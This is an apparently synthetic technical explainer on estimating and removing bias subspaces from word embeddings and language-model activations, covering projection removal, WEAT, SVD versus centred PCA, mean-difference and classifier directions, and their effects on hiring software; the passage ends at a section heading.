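# One direction or several: estimating and removing a bias subspace in neural representations

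## Background: word vectors, directions and projections

A bias subspace is the part of a language model's vector space in which a demographic property, such as gender, shifts the vectors for words and texts. Researchers estimate it from pairs of inputs that differ only in that property, like "she" and "he", and then subtract it from the vectors, hoping that systems using them will treat people alike. The method became well known through Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, who found a single gender direction in word vectors trained on Google News articles. Most later work has also used one direction. Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *VERB*, a paper on a tool for visualising such methods, call it "quite rare" to use more. How common the practice is doesn't establish whether one direction is enough.

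### Words and texts as vectors

A vector is a list of numbers. A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, and the one that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied has 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and phrases. An algorithm (word2vec, in that case) goes through a large body of text, without any definitions, and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The vectors for "nurse" and "physician" are close because the two words appear in similar sentences, and the numbers also reflect whatever else those sentences have in common.

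Giving each word a single vector is crude, because "man" then has the same embedding in "oh man!" and in "man the station". Transformers, the networks behind current language models, instead use the surrounding text to compute a new vector, called an activation, for each word or piece of a word at every layer. A network can also produce one vector for a whole text, such as a résumé. Vendors sell such networks as "embedding models", though the vector is strictly an activation because it depends on the input. Embeddings and activations are both called representations, and the same geometry applies to both.

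That geometry starts with the inner product of two vectors, $u \cdot v$: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The length of a vector, $\|v\|$, is the square root of $v \cdot v$. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, −1 means that they point opposite ways, and 0 means that they are orthogonal, or at right angles. Cosine is the usual measure of similarity between words, but it is an imperfect proxy for similarity of meaning, as Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) note in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*.

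A direction is a vector of length 1. All its multiples together form a line through the origin. Two orthogonal directions span a plane, and $r$ of them span a subspace of dimension, or rank, $r$. To project a vector $v$ onto a subspace $B$ with orthogonal directions $b_1, \dots, b_r$, take the inner product of $v$ with each direction and add up the pieces:

$$v_B = \sum_{j=1}^{r} (v \cdot b_j)\, b_j$$

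Projection removal replaces $v$ by $v - v_B$. For example, let $v = (2, 1, 3)$ and $g = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. Then $v \cdot g = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2$, so the component of $v$ along $g$ is $2g = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$. The inner product of this remainder with $g$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so it has no component along $g$, and the vector's length has fallen only from about 3.7 to 3.2. Removing a second direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, which has length 1. This second step removes the 3, the largest entry in the original vector, regardless of what it represented.

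### Why a difference can stand for an attribute

The idea that subtracting one word's vector from another's isolates a property comes from early work on analogies. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, recounts the best-known example, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies closest to the vector for "queen". So "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". Subtraction cancels what the two words in a pair share (both are people, or both are royal) and keeps what differs between them.

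Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate the logic with a simplified example. If "grandmother" were exactly "wise" plus "gal", and "grandfather" exactly "wise" plus "guy", then "grandmother" minus "grandfather" would equal "gal" minus "guy". Every gendered pair built this way would yield the same difference vector. The same arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", the analogy in the paper's title.

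With real word pairs, differences such as "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man" point in similar directions but are not parallel. Some pairs differ in usage as well as gender. For example, people use "grandfather" as a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, but don't use "grandmother" that way. Pairs also carry different stereotypes, and any finite body of text adds noise to the word counts. If the directions differ only because of noise, averaging over pairs should recover a single gender direction, but if part of the variation is systematic, gender spans more than one dimension.

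In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) separate two regularities that the standard analogy test conflates. Differences between countries and cities may point in roughly the same direction even for mismatched pairs, such as France with London and China with Ottawa, because countries as a class lie apart from cities as a class. A consistent relation between correctly matched pairs, such as France with Paris and China with Beijing, is a stronger finding. They consider the standard test flawed but still find linguistic regularities in several popular embeddings. Differences between words therefore carry usable information, but a direction shared across gendered pairs might reflect the gap between two groups of words more than anything specific to each pair.

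A protected attribute is a demographic property, such as gender, race or religion, on which a system's treatment of people should not depend. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, test hiring software for bias related to sex, age, place of residence, language and disability. A protected attribute can still be a legitimate part of a word's meaning. For example, "mother" should differ from "father" in gender. The problem is gender associations in words such as "nurse" or "programmer", whose definitions don't mention gender.

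### Direct and associative bias

Once a gender direction $g$ is in hand, the obvious thing to measure is how far neutral words lean along it. This is direct bias. For a set $N$ of neutral words, Bolukbasi and colleagues define it as

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

where the exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. With $c = 1$ it is the average absolute cosine. With $c = 0$, any lean at all counts in full, which might suit a decision like college admissions, where even a slight preference is unacceptable. For 327 occupation words they obtained 0.08 at $c = 1$. For scale, two random directions in 300 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.05 on average, so the typical occupation leans only somewhat further than chance would have it, and the average hides the extremes, such as "homemaker" at one end and "maestro" at the other.

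Bias can also appear in which words lie close to one another, whatever their component along $g$; this is called associative bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", though none of the three words is gendered by definition. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, drawing on earlier work by Gonen and Goldberg, give an example that a measure based only on the gender direction would miss: "math" and "delicate" might each be equally similar to "he" and "she" and still lie near different stereotyped words, "scientific" for "math" and "caring" for "delicate".

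The standard measure of associative bias is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair up concepts. WEAT needs two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (male and female names, say), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (career and family words). In this test "attribute" just means the words on the other side of the comparison. Each target word $w$ gets a score for how much closer it lies to $A$ than to $B$:

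$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak give a toy example in which $A$ contains "boss" and "architect" and $B$ contains "nurse" and "receptionist". The word "he" has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the words in $A$ and 0.2 and 0.1 with those in $B$, so its score is the difference between the averages, 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. "Man" scores 0.3, "she" −0.3 and "woman" −0.6. The male average is 0.4 and the female average is −0.45, a gap of 0.85. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.44, gives a $d$ of about 1.9.

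A $d$ of zero means no difference between the target sets, and a positive value means that $X$ is more strongly associated with $A$, relative to $B$, than $Y$ is. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For male and female names with career and family words, Caliskan and colleagues found 1.81, against 0.72 in the corresponding test on people, but they warn against comparing them because the "subjects" in WEAT are words. With target sets of equal size, $d$ cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation covers both sets together and so cannot be less than half the gap between their averages.

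A small gap in cosines can produce a large $d$. If every male name scored 0.01 and every female name −0.01, $d$ would be 2. We also can't tell from $d$ which set is responsible, since both might lie nearer to career words, one slightly more than the other. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated data with no built-in bias and easily obtained results like the published ones, which they attribute to small word lists and to averaging before testing. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. A WEAT result is best read as a sign that associations exist, and is poorly suited to fine comparisons of their strength.

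WEAT is defined without a gender direction, but the two are related. For vectors of length 1, the numerator of the WEAT formula equals the inner product of two differences: the average of $X$ minus the average of $Y$, and the average of $A$ minus the average of $B$. With names and career words, it measures how far the difference between male and female names points the same way as the difference between career and family words. Subtracting one direction from the vectors changes only the part of the inner product along that direction. If the difference between the names has other components that align with the career–family difference, they will still contribute to the numerator.

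### One line or several

Whether changing a protected attribute moves representations along one line or several matters for hiring software. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a kind of system in which a network turns the job advertisement and every résumé into vectors. The software ranks applicants by the cosine between each résumé's vector and the advertisement's, and only the top few go through to the next stage. Yashwant and colleagues regard this kind of ranking as typical of modern matching systems.

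Suppose that replacing a man's name with a woman's shifts a résumé vector by −0.20 along one direction and −0.10 along a second, orthogonal direction, and that the advertisement's vector has components of 0.15 and 0.20 along the same two directions. Ignoring changes in length, the first direction lowers the applicant's score by 0.03 and the second lowers it by 0.02. If only the first direction is removed, her score is still 0.02 lower. If applicants' scores are 0.01 apart, she drops two places, yet an auditor who measured only direct bias along the removed direction would report no bias.

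Removing more directions as a precaution can do damage, because each removal also deletes any other information the vectors carried along that direction. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found that word vectors moved steadily further from their original positions with each direction they removed. Removing only one direction per attribute can do damage too. When Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, set the components of activations along one race and one gender direction to zero, two of the language models they tested still worked well, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

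Some researchers doubt that bias can be separated from meaning at all. In Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post on the WEAT paper, Arvind Narayanan argued that debiasing a representation "necessarily harms meaning", and that a system should instead learn not to act on the associations it has. The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in the comments that "male" may correlate with "doctor" but is hardly part of what "doctor" means. Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the paper with Narayanan, replied that the meaning of a term is the expectations people have for its use. Her view implies that removing any direction removes some meaning, while Daumé's implies that removing a well-chosen direction might not, which leaves the practical problem of finding that direction.

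Courts and regulators are unlikely to wait for that argument to be settled. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, and under the four-fifths rule in the United States, a selection procedure is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites the case and audits fourteen language models making yes-or-no interview decisions. The one model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Models from 2024 onwards showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Projection removal at least does not depend on which group the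 bias favours, because it removes a component whatever its sign.

Seshadri and colleagues measured how often a résumé dropped out of the top five in a ranking by cosine similarity when they changed only the first name to one suggesting another gender or race. This happened about 46% of the time across four commercial embedding models. Much of the effect had little to do with demographics. Swapping a name for another from the same group had a similar effect, and in one model replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of the top five. The difference between the embeddings of two versions of one résumé therefore mixes the effect of gender with the effect of changing the text at all, and a direction taken from a single pair would include both.

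## Estimating a bias subspace from paired differences

Researchers separate the effect of gender from other effects of rewording by collecting many pairs and looking for what their differences have in common. They usually use singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into orthogonal directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix each accounts for. The calculation is short but easy to get wrong. Two programs written from the same description can return perpendicular directions, usually because one subtracts an average first.

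### From pairs to a matrix

Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, describes the estimation steps for attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. Jahan takes sentences from WinoBias, a test set in which a pronoun refers to a person in one of two occupations, and swaps every gendered pronoun for its opposite. The estimate uses up to 400 of the resulting 1,584 pairs. Forming pairs is simpler with word embeddings, since "he" and "she" are already a pair.

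Each side of a pair then needs a single vector. A word embedding is already one, but with a transformer the researcher has to choose a layer and the tokens (words or pieces of words) whose vectors to use. Jahan averages a head's output over the tokens that differ between the two texts. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), Chand, Baca and Ferrara average the final layer's vectors over all the tokens in short phrases such as "He is" and "She is". *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, takes the last token's vector at each of 80 layers.

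The difference between two paired texts depends on whether we average their token vectors or use only the last one. GPT-2 computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so tokens before the pronoun have identical vectors in both texts, and their differences are zero. Averaging over the whole text includes those zeros. If only 5 of 20 tokens come at or after the pronoun, the averaged difference is a quarter of what those 5 would give alone. Using the last token avoids this dilution, but the difference then depends on how much information about the pronoun has reached the end of the text.

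The choice of layer also matters, because a direction estimated at one layer may not work at another. Chand and colleagues compute their direction from the final layer, then remove it at the second-to-last layer in one method and at each of the last five layers in another. This works only to the extent that the gender direction is the same across these layers.

The paired difference for pair $i$ is $d_i = a_i - b_i$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the vectors for the two sides of the pair. The $n$ differences are the rows of the difference matrix $D$. Jahan's $D$ for one attention head in BERT, whose output has 64 numbers, has up to 400 rows and 64 columns.

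### What the decomposition finds

SVD writes $D$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$D = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top$$

The right singular vectors $v_j$ are orthogonal directions in the space of representations. The singular values $\sigma_j$ are nonnegative and listed in descending order. The entries of $u_j$ give the sign and relative size of each pair's difference along $v_j$.

To see why these directions are useful, take any direction $v$ of length 1. The product $Dv$ lists the inner product of every difference with $v$, so $\|Dv\|^2 = v^\top D^\top D\, v$ adds up the squared components of all the differences along $v$. The first right singular vector makes this sum as large as it can be, and the sum then equals $\sigma_1^2$. The second does the same among directions orthogonal to the first, and so on. (In the language of linear algebra, the $v_j$ are the eigenvectors of $D^\top D$ and the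 $\sigma_j^2$ are its eigenvalues.) Together the squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the differences:

$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|d_i\|^2$$

Dividing $\sigma_j^2$ by this total gives the share that lies along $v_j$.

The bias subspace of rank $r$ is the span of the top $r$ right singular vectors. With those vectors as the rows of a matrix $V$, Jahan replaces each head output $x$ by

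$$x' = x - V^\top V x$$

$Vx$ computes the $r$ inner products and $V^\top$ maps them back to the original space, so this is ordinary projection removal in matrix form. Jahan sets $r$ to 4 and notes that $r = 1$ gives the single-direction estimate of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The same formula appears in *FairLangProc* (2025), which presents a Python package for fairness in language processing that lets users set the number of directions.

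After the removal, the squared lengths of the paired differences add up to the sum of the remaining $\sigma_j^2$. No other choice of $r$ directions would leave a smaller total. So the SVD gives the $r$-dimensional subspace whose removal brings counterparts closest together in total squared distance.

Suppose four pairs give the differences (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1). All four share a shift of 2 along the first axis, and each also has some variation of its own. Multiplying out gives

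$$D^\top D = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first direction is therefore the first axis, which accounts for 16 of the total squared length of 20, or 80%. Removing it leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), whose squared lengths add up to the other 4. When reading a plot, it matters whether the singular values have been squared, because the unsquared values are 4, 1.41 and 1.41, and the first is only 59% of their sum.

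### Subtracting the average can remove the signal

Many papers describe this step as principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. PCA usually begins by subtracting the average row from every row. *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009) compares this standard version with "uncentred PCA", the SVD of the raw matrix. Centring is sensible for most data, since the average only shows where the data are located. But the average of paired differences is the shift that all the pairs share, so centring removes what the researcher wants to find.

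In the example the average difference is (2, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves the four small vectors (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1), and the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The shared shift is gone. In PCA, the second and third axes now have equal variance, and removing both would leave the gender shift untouched.

The same thing happens in general. Write each difference as $d_i = \bar d + e_i$, where $\bar d$ is the average difference and the deviations $e_i$ add up to zero. Then

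$$D^\top D = \sum_i (\bar d + e_i)(\bar d + e_i)^\top = n\,\bar d \bar d^\top + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

because the cross terms contain $\sum_i e_i$, which is zero. The first part is the shared shift and the second is the scatter around it. Centring across pairs deletes the first part and keeps the second.

The first direction the uncentred SVD finds depends on whether the mean or the variation about it contributes more to the sum of squares. Gallagher, O'Sullivan and Palacios (2020), in *The Effect of Data Centering on PCA Models*, a white paper from a software company, divide the sum of squares due to the mean by the sum of squares about it. In their data, once this ratio passed about 2.1, the first uncentred component pointed almost exactly towards the mean. In the four-pair example the ratio is 16 to 4, or 4. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) explains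 that when the first uncentred direction lines up exactly with the mean, centring removes it and moves every later direction up one place. In that case, a researcher who centres and then keeps one direction would be keeping the uncentred SVD's second direction.

Centring within each pair is harmless. It means subtracting the midpoint of a pair, $(a_i + b_i)/2$, from both of its vectors. What remains is $d_i/2$ on one side and $-d_i/2$ on the other. A matrix $W$ of all these rows averages to zero, so PCA has nothing left to subtract, and

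$$W^\top W = \sum_i 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\, d_i d_i^\top = \tfrac{1}{2} D^\top D$$

Halving the matrix doesn't change the directions or their shares. In the example, the matrix becomes diag(8, 1, 1), with 80% still on the first axis. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) proved that the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues is PCA on a matrix of this kind.

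They then used the result to test whether the effect of gender lies in a flat subspace, as the whole approach assumes. They built curved versions with five non-linear kernels, functions that compute inner products in a larger space, and compared them with the flat version. The curved versions did about as well as the flat one on WEAT and on stereotyped occupations. Straight directions therefore seem to be a reasonable choice for static embeddings, however many are used.

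Subtracting a local average also works when an attribute has more than two values. *GGSS* (2026), which introduces a method for models that take images as input, starts from sets of images that differ only in, say, a person's race. For each set, it computes the shift of each racial category's activation from the average over all categories, using the geometry of a sphere. It then takes the leading right singular vectors of these shifts. With two categories and flat geometry, the shifts are plus and minus half the paired difference.

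### What papers and released code do

The confusion goes back to the original paper, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that they took the principal components of ten difference vectors. In a comment in Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements their method, a programmer calls this a mistake in the article and points to their released code for what they actually did. Responsibly subtracts the midpoint of each pair before running PCA, as does WEFE, another library for measuring and reducing bias in embeddings. Fair Embedding Engine's *Source code for fee.visualize.pca_components* describes PCA on a set of differences, but the code also centres within pairs. These mismatches are harmless because all this code gives the same directions as an uncentred SVD. But someone who follows the original paper's wording and runs standard PCA on the ten differences will lose the shared shift.

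Other authors avoid the problem by leaving the matrix of differences uncentred. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) stacks the differences and takes the top singular vector. Rathore and colleagues likewise use the first component of the differences, and note that these vectors need no centring. The advice is good but could be stronger, because centring subtracts the mean difference and can therefore remove much of the bias direction being estimated.

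Kresin and colleagues' 2026 study of word embeddings leaves it unclear whether the differences were centred. They assume that the differences are "zero-mean centered across pairs", but their formula for the covariance matrix multiplies the difference matrix by its own transpose without subtracting the mean. If the differences averaged to zero, the male and female words in the pairs would have the same average vector, and there would be no shared gender shift to find. Real pairs in a consistent order have such a shift. The printed formula keeps it, but centring the differences first to match the stated assumption would remove it. The percentages of variance they report would mean quite different things in the two cases.

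Chand and colleagues write that they perform PCA on the differences and keep the first component, but they don't say whether they centre the differences. They describe this component as the dominant direction of variance, which fits the centred version better because variance is, strictly, spread around the mean. However, they also credit the method to Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose code keeps the shared shift.

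Centring across pairs is sometimes deliberate. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) examines language models that grade other models' answers, and measures how a biasing cue displaces their activations. It counts dimensions using the centred covariance of these displacements at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting shares of variance are a valid measure of how the displacement varies between examples. However, they leave out any displacement common to all examples, so they can't show what fraction of the whole effect lies along one direction.

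Results in Hindi suggest how much this can matter. Kirtane and Anand (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi*, estimated a gender direction both from PCA on the differences and from PCA on words centred within pairs. By the algebra above, the two directions should coincide unless the average was subtracted from the differences, but removing them had very different effects. One test checks whether emotion words rank in the same order by closeness to male words as by closeness to female words, scoring identical rankings as 100%. For words related to anger, the score was 57.2% before removal, 94.5% after removing the direction from the pair-centred words, and 38.1% after removing the direction from the differences. Centring the differences across pairs would explain why the directions differ, but the results don't prove that this happened. A second measure, based on distances,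 favoured the direction from the differences.

*Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, documents a clearer case in repeng, a library for extracting concept vectors from language models. A concept vector can be computed by taking the activation $p$ for one fixed prompt, such as "Tell me about oceans.", and subtracting the activations $q_i$ for a list of baseline words. Each difference is $p - q_i$, and their average is $p - \bar q$. Centring the differences cancels $p$ and leaves only $-(q_i - \bar q)$. At every layer, the library's direction had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first component of the baseline words alone, so it contained nothing about oceans. When bamdad split the data in half and compared the directions from each half, their similarity was only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the average difference. The bug report covers only this kind of input, not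 repeng's normal use, in which both prompts vary.

Reversing the order of about half the pairs protects the signal even when the software centres. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025), the researchers computed 4,000 differences between fast and slow reasoning, half of them in reverse order, before running PCA. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a similar step, multiplying each difference by a random +1 or −1. If $b_i$ are the random signs and $m$ is the average of the signed differences $b_i d_i$, centring removes $n\, m m^\top$. On average over the coin flips, the cross terms cancel and

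$$\mathbb{E}\left[n\, m m^\top\right] = \frac{1}{n} D^\top D$$

So centring removes, on average, only a fraction $1/n$, the same along every direction. This hardly matters with thousands of pairs.

Two easy checks help when it is unclear whether code centres the differences across pairs. Centring $n$ differences leaves at most $n - 1$ nonzero singular values, so if ten pairs yield ten nonzero values, the code did not centre them. The second check is the cosine between the first direction and the average difference. A value near zero suggests centring, although pairs in mixed order or a single very long difference can also produce one.

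### Length and order

Squaring gives long differences extra weight. If we add a fifth difference, (0, 6, 0), to the four in the example, the matrix becomes diag(16, 38, 2). Such a difference could arise because one of the words has an unrelated second meaning, like "grandfather" used as a verb. Its squared length is 36, more than the other four combined, so the first direction becomes the second axis, which now accounts for 38 of the total 56, or 68%. Removing that direction leaves four of the five pairs with their full shift of 2 along the first axis.

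Scaling each difference to length 1 before the SVD limits the influence of the fifth difference. The four original differences all have length $\sqrt{5}$, so each now contributes 4/5 to the first axis, and the fifth contributes 1 to the second. The matrix is diag(3.2, 1.4, 0.4), and the first axis again has the largest share, 64% of the total.

| Differences | Treatment before SVD | First direction | Share |
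|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | (1, 0, 0) | 80% |
| Four | Average subtracted | Tie: (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 50% each |
| Five | None | (0, 1, 0) | 68% |
| Five | Average subtracted | (−0.30, 0.95, 0) | 94% |
| Five | Each scaled to length 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 64% |

One of the worst directions in the table explains the largest share of variance. Subtracting the average from the five differences gives a first component that explains 94% of the remaining variance, and nearly all of that comes from the odd pair. A large share means only that the differences, after any preprocessing, lie close to a line. The Responsibly toolkit stops with an error if the first component explains less than half of the variance, but a direction dominated by one outlier could easily pass that check.

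Scaling also has a drawback. If the two sides of a pair barely differ, their difference may be mostly noise, and scaling gives it the same weight as the clearest pair in the set. *Representation Engineering* (2023) normalises every difference before PCA. Kresin and colleagues instead scale the word vectors to length 1 before subtracting, which does not make the differences equal in length, because two unit vectors can be anywhere from 0 to 2 apart. As noted earlier, long texts can have shorter differences because averaging over all the tokens dilutes them, so the choice of whether to scale partly determines how much long texts count.

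The order within each pair doesn't affect an uncentred SVD. Swapping "he" and "she" turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, and $(-d_i)(-d_i)^\top = d_i d_i^\top$, so $D^\top D$ stays the same. But the order can completely change the average difference. Reversing the second and fourth differences in the original example gives (2, 1, 0), (−2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 1). Their average is (0, 0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to the original average, the shared shift. The SVD still puts 80% on the first axis.

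The SVD does not determine the sign of each direction, since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well. The sign does not affect removal, because $(x \cdot v)v$ is the same for both, but it matters when identifying which end of the line is male or pushing a model towards one end. To choose the sign, Responsibly compares the direction with the difference between two reference words and flips it if necessary. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a toolkit for adjusting the behaviour of language models, uses the average projections of the two groups instead.

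The software can also make the estimated direction vary. For large vectors, the PCA routine in repeng uses a randomised approximation, and bamdad found that its random seed was not fixed. Directions for strong concepts were still stable, but for weak or abstract concepts, the cosine between directions from different runs on identical data fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Using the full decomposition fixed this.

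### Other ways to find a direction

One can also skip the subtraction and run PCA on the gendered words themselves. Rathore and colleagues include this among the four methods in their visualisation tool, using words such as "man", "woman", "brother" and "sister". But gender may not be the main way in which the words differ. Suppose that "king" is (1, 3), "queen" (−1, 3), "man" (1, −3) and "woman" (−1, −3), with gender on the first axis and royalty on the second. The squared entries add up to 4 for gender and 36 for royalty, so PCA's first component is the royalty direction, with 90% of the variance. The paired differences are both (2, 0), so their SVD returns the gender direction with 100%.

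The mean difference, the average vector of one group minus the average of the other, is simpler. With pairs it equals $\bar d$. It doesn't depend on the pairing, so it also works for unpaired groups and groups of different sizes. Dev and Phillips used it for first names, since "John" and "Amy" are not opposites the way "he" and "she" are. They took the ten most common unambiguous male and female names and compared the mean difference with the SVD direction from gendered word pairs. The inner product was 0.809, an angle of about 36 degrees. That is close for 300-dimensional vectors, but removing one of these directions still leaves the other with about 59% of its length.

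Removing the mean difference guarantees that the two groups have the same average afterwards, but removing the top singular vector does not. In the example with five differences, the mean difference is (1.6, 1.2, 0), and removing the SVD direction, the second axis, leaves the group averages 1.6 apart. Removing the mean difference closes that gap but leaves individual counterparts further apart than removing the SVD direction does. The total squared length of the differences falls from 56 to 32, rather than to 18.

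A third alternative, which also doesn't require pairs, is to train a linear classifier to tell the groups apart and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary, called the classifier normal. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, with groups of equal size and training from zero, the normal points along the mean difference after the first step, but later steps can turn it away. This is because a classifier favours directions in which the groups overlap least. Suppose the group averages differ by (2, 2), and each group has variance 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second, with no correlation between them. The best linear boundary for bell-shaped groups then has a normal of about (0.99, 0.11), which is nearly the first axis. Removing this direction reduces the distance between the averages from 2.8 to about 1.8, and the remaining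 difference is mostly along the noisier axis. A new classifier could detect that difference, which is why some methods train classifiers repeatedly.

Most direct comparisons of these estimators come from work on steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Im and Li tested them on seven behaviours in Llama-7B-Chat, such as refusing requests. The mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal it reached 90%, against 80% for the classifier and 64% for PCA on the differences. They also proved that the mean difference is the best single vector for moving one side of each pair onto the other, in the sense of average squared error. The proof rests on the same split into mean and scatter:

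$$\mathbb{E}\,\|d - v\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|d - \bar d\|^2 + \|\bar d - v\|^2$$

Only the last term depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v = \bar d$.

This is weaker evidence against the SVD than it seems. Im and Li define their PCA direction as the one along which the differences vary most, and note that it is undefined when all the differences are identical. That is true of centred PCA, but an uncentred SVD would recover the common difference exactly. Their theorem also concerns adding one fixed vector to every activation, whereas projection removal subtracts a different amount from each.

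Other steering results differ on which estimator is best. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), PCA on the differences did best in the main comparison. Results in *EasySteer* were mixed: on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, PCA beat the mean difference by 62.7% to 56.8% in Llama-3.1-8B but lost by 59.2% to 60.1% in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which studies models that score answers during training, computes the mean difference and projects it out. It cites a benchmark in which the mean difference was the best method for detecting concepts. These rankings don't establish which estimator is best for removing gender or race.

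In some data there is a stronger reason to prefer the mean difference, which is that the SVD finds the same directions whatever the sign of each difference. Im and Li's pairs end in the letter of an answer, A or B. If the desired answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, each difference contains the behaviour plus or minus the difference between the letters. Suppose the behaviour contributes 1 along the first axis and the letters contribute ±3 along the second, so that the differences alternate between (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which contains only the behaviour. The SVD's first direction is the letter axis, which accounts for 90% of the total squared length of the differences, and centring across pairs doesn't put the behaviour first either. Résumé pairs could have the same problem if the man's name is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the woman's.

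But an effect that changes sign can also be the bias itself. Replacing "he" with "she" might raise an applicant's score for a nursing job and lower it by the same amount for an engineering job. These changes average to zero, so the mean difference would miss the effect. The SVD would keep it, and would give it a separate direction if it is distinct from the shared gender shift. The mean difference also gives only one direction, however many pairs are used, so it can't show whether one is enough.

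## The gender direction of Bolukbasi et al. as the rank-one case

The SVD can return as many directions as there are pairs, so the user has to choose how many to keep. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept one in 2016, while an earlier attempt they cite removed two.

### Two directions in 2015

In the blog post *Rejecting the gender binary*, Schmidt (2015) asked what a body of text would look like if gender left no pattern in it. Schmidt used 500-dimensional word embeddings trained on about 14 million RateMyProfessors reviews of college teachers, and subtracted every word's component along "he" minus "she", then its component along "man" minus "woman". Before the subtractions, the words closest to "she" included "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards, the closest was "he", and "guy" had moved from 1,826th closest to about sixth. The nearest neighbour of "bossy" had been "pushy", and now "bossy" was also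 close to "arrogant" and "cocky".

Removing two directions in turn fully removes the plane they span only if they are orthogonal. Suppose "he" minus "she" points along (1, 0) and "man" minus "woman" along (0.6, 0.8). The word vector (0, 1) has no component along the pronoun direction, so removing that direction doesn't change it. Its component along the second direction is 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a pronoun component of −0.48. The singular vectors of a difference matrix are orthogonal, so removing several of them doesn't cause this problem.

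Schmidt removed gender from every word, including "he" and "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted "nurse" to become neutral while "queen" stayed female, so they needed a longer procedure. They also combined the evidence from all their word pairs into a single direction, whereas Schmidt had used one dimension per pair.

### Ten pairs and one matrix

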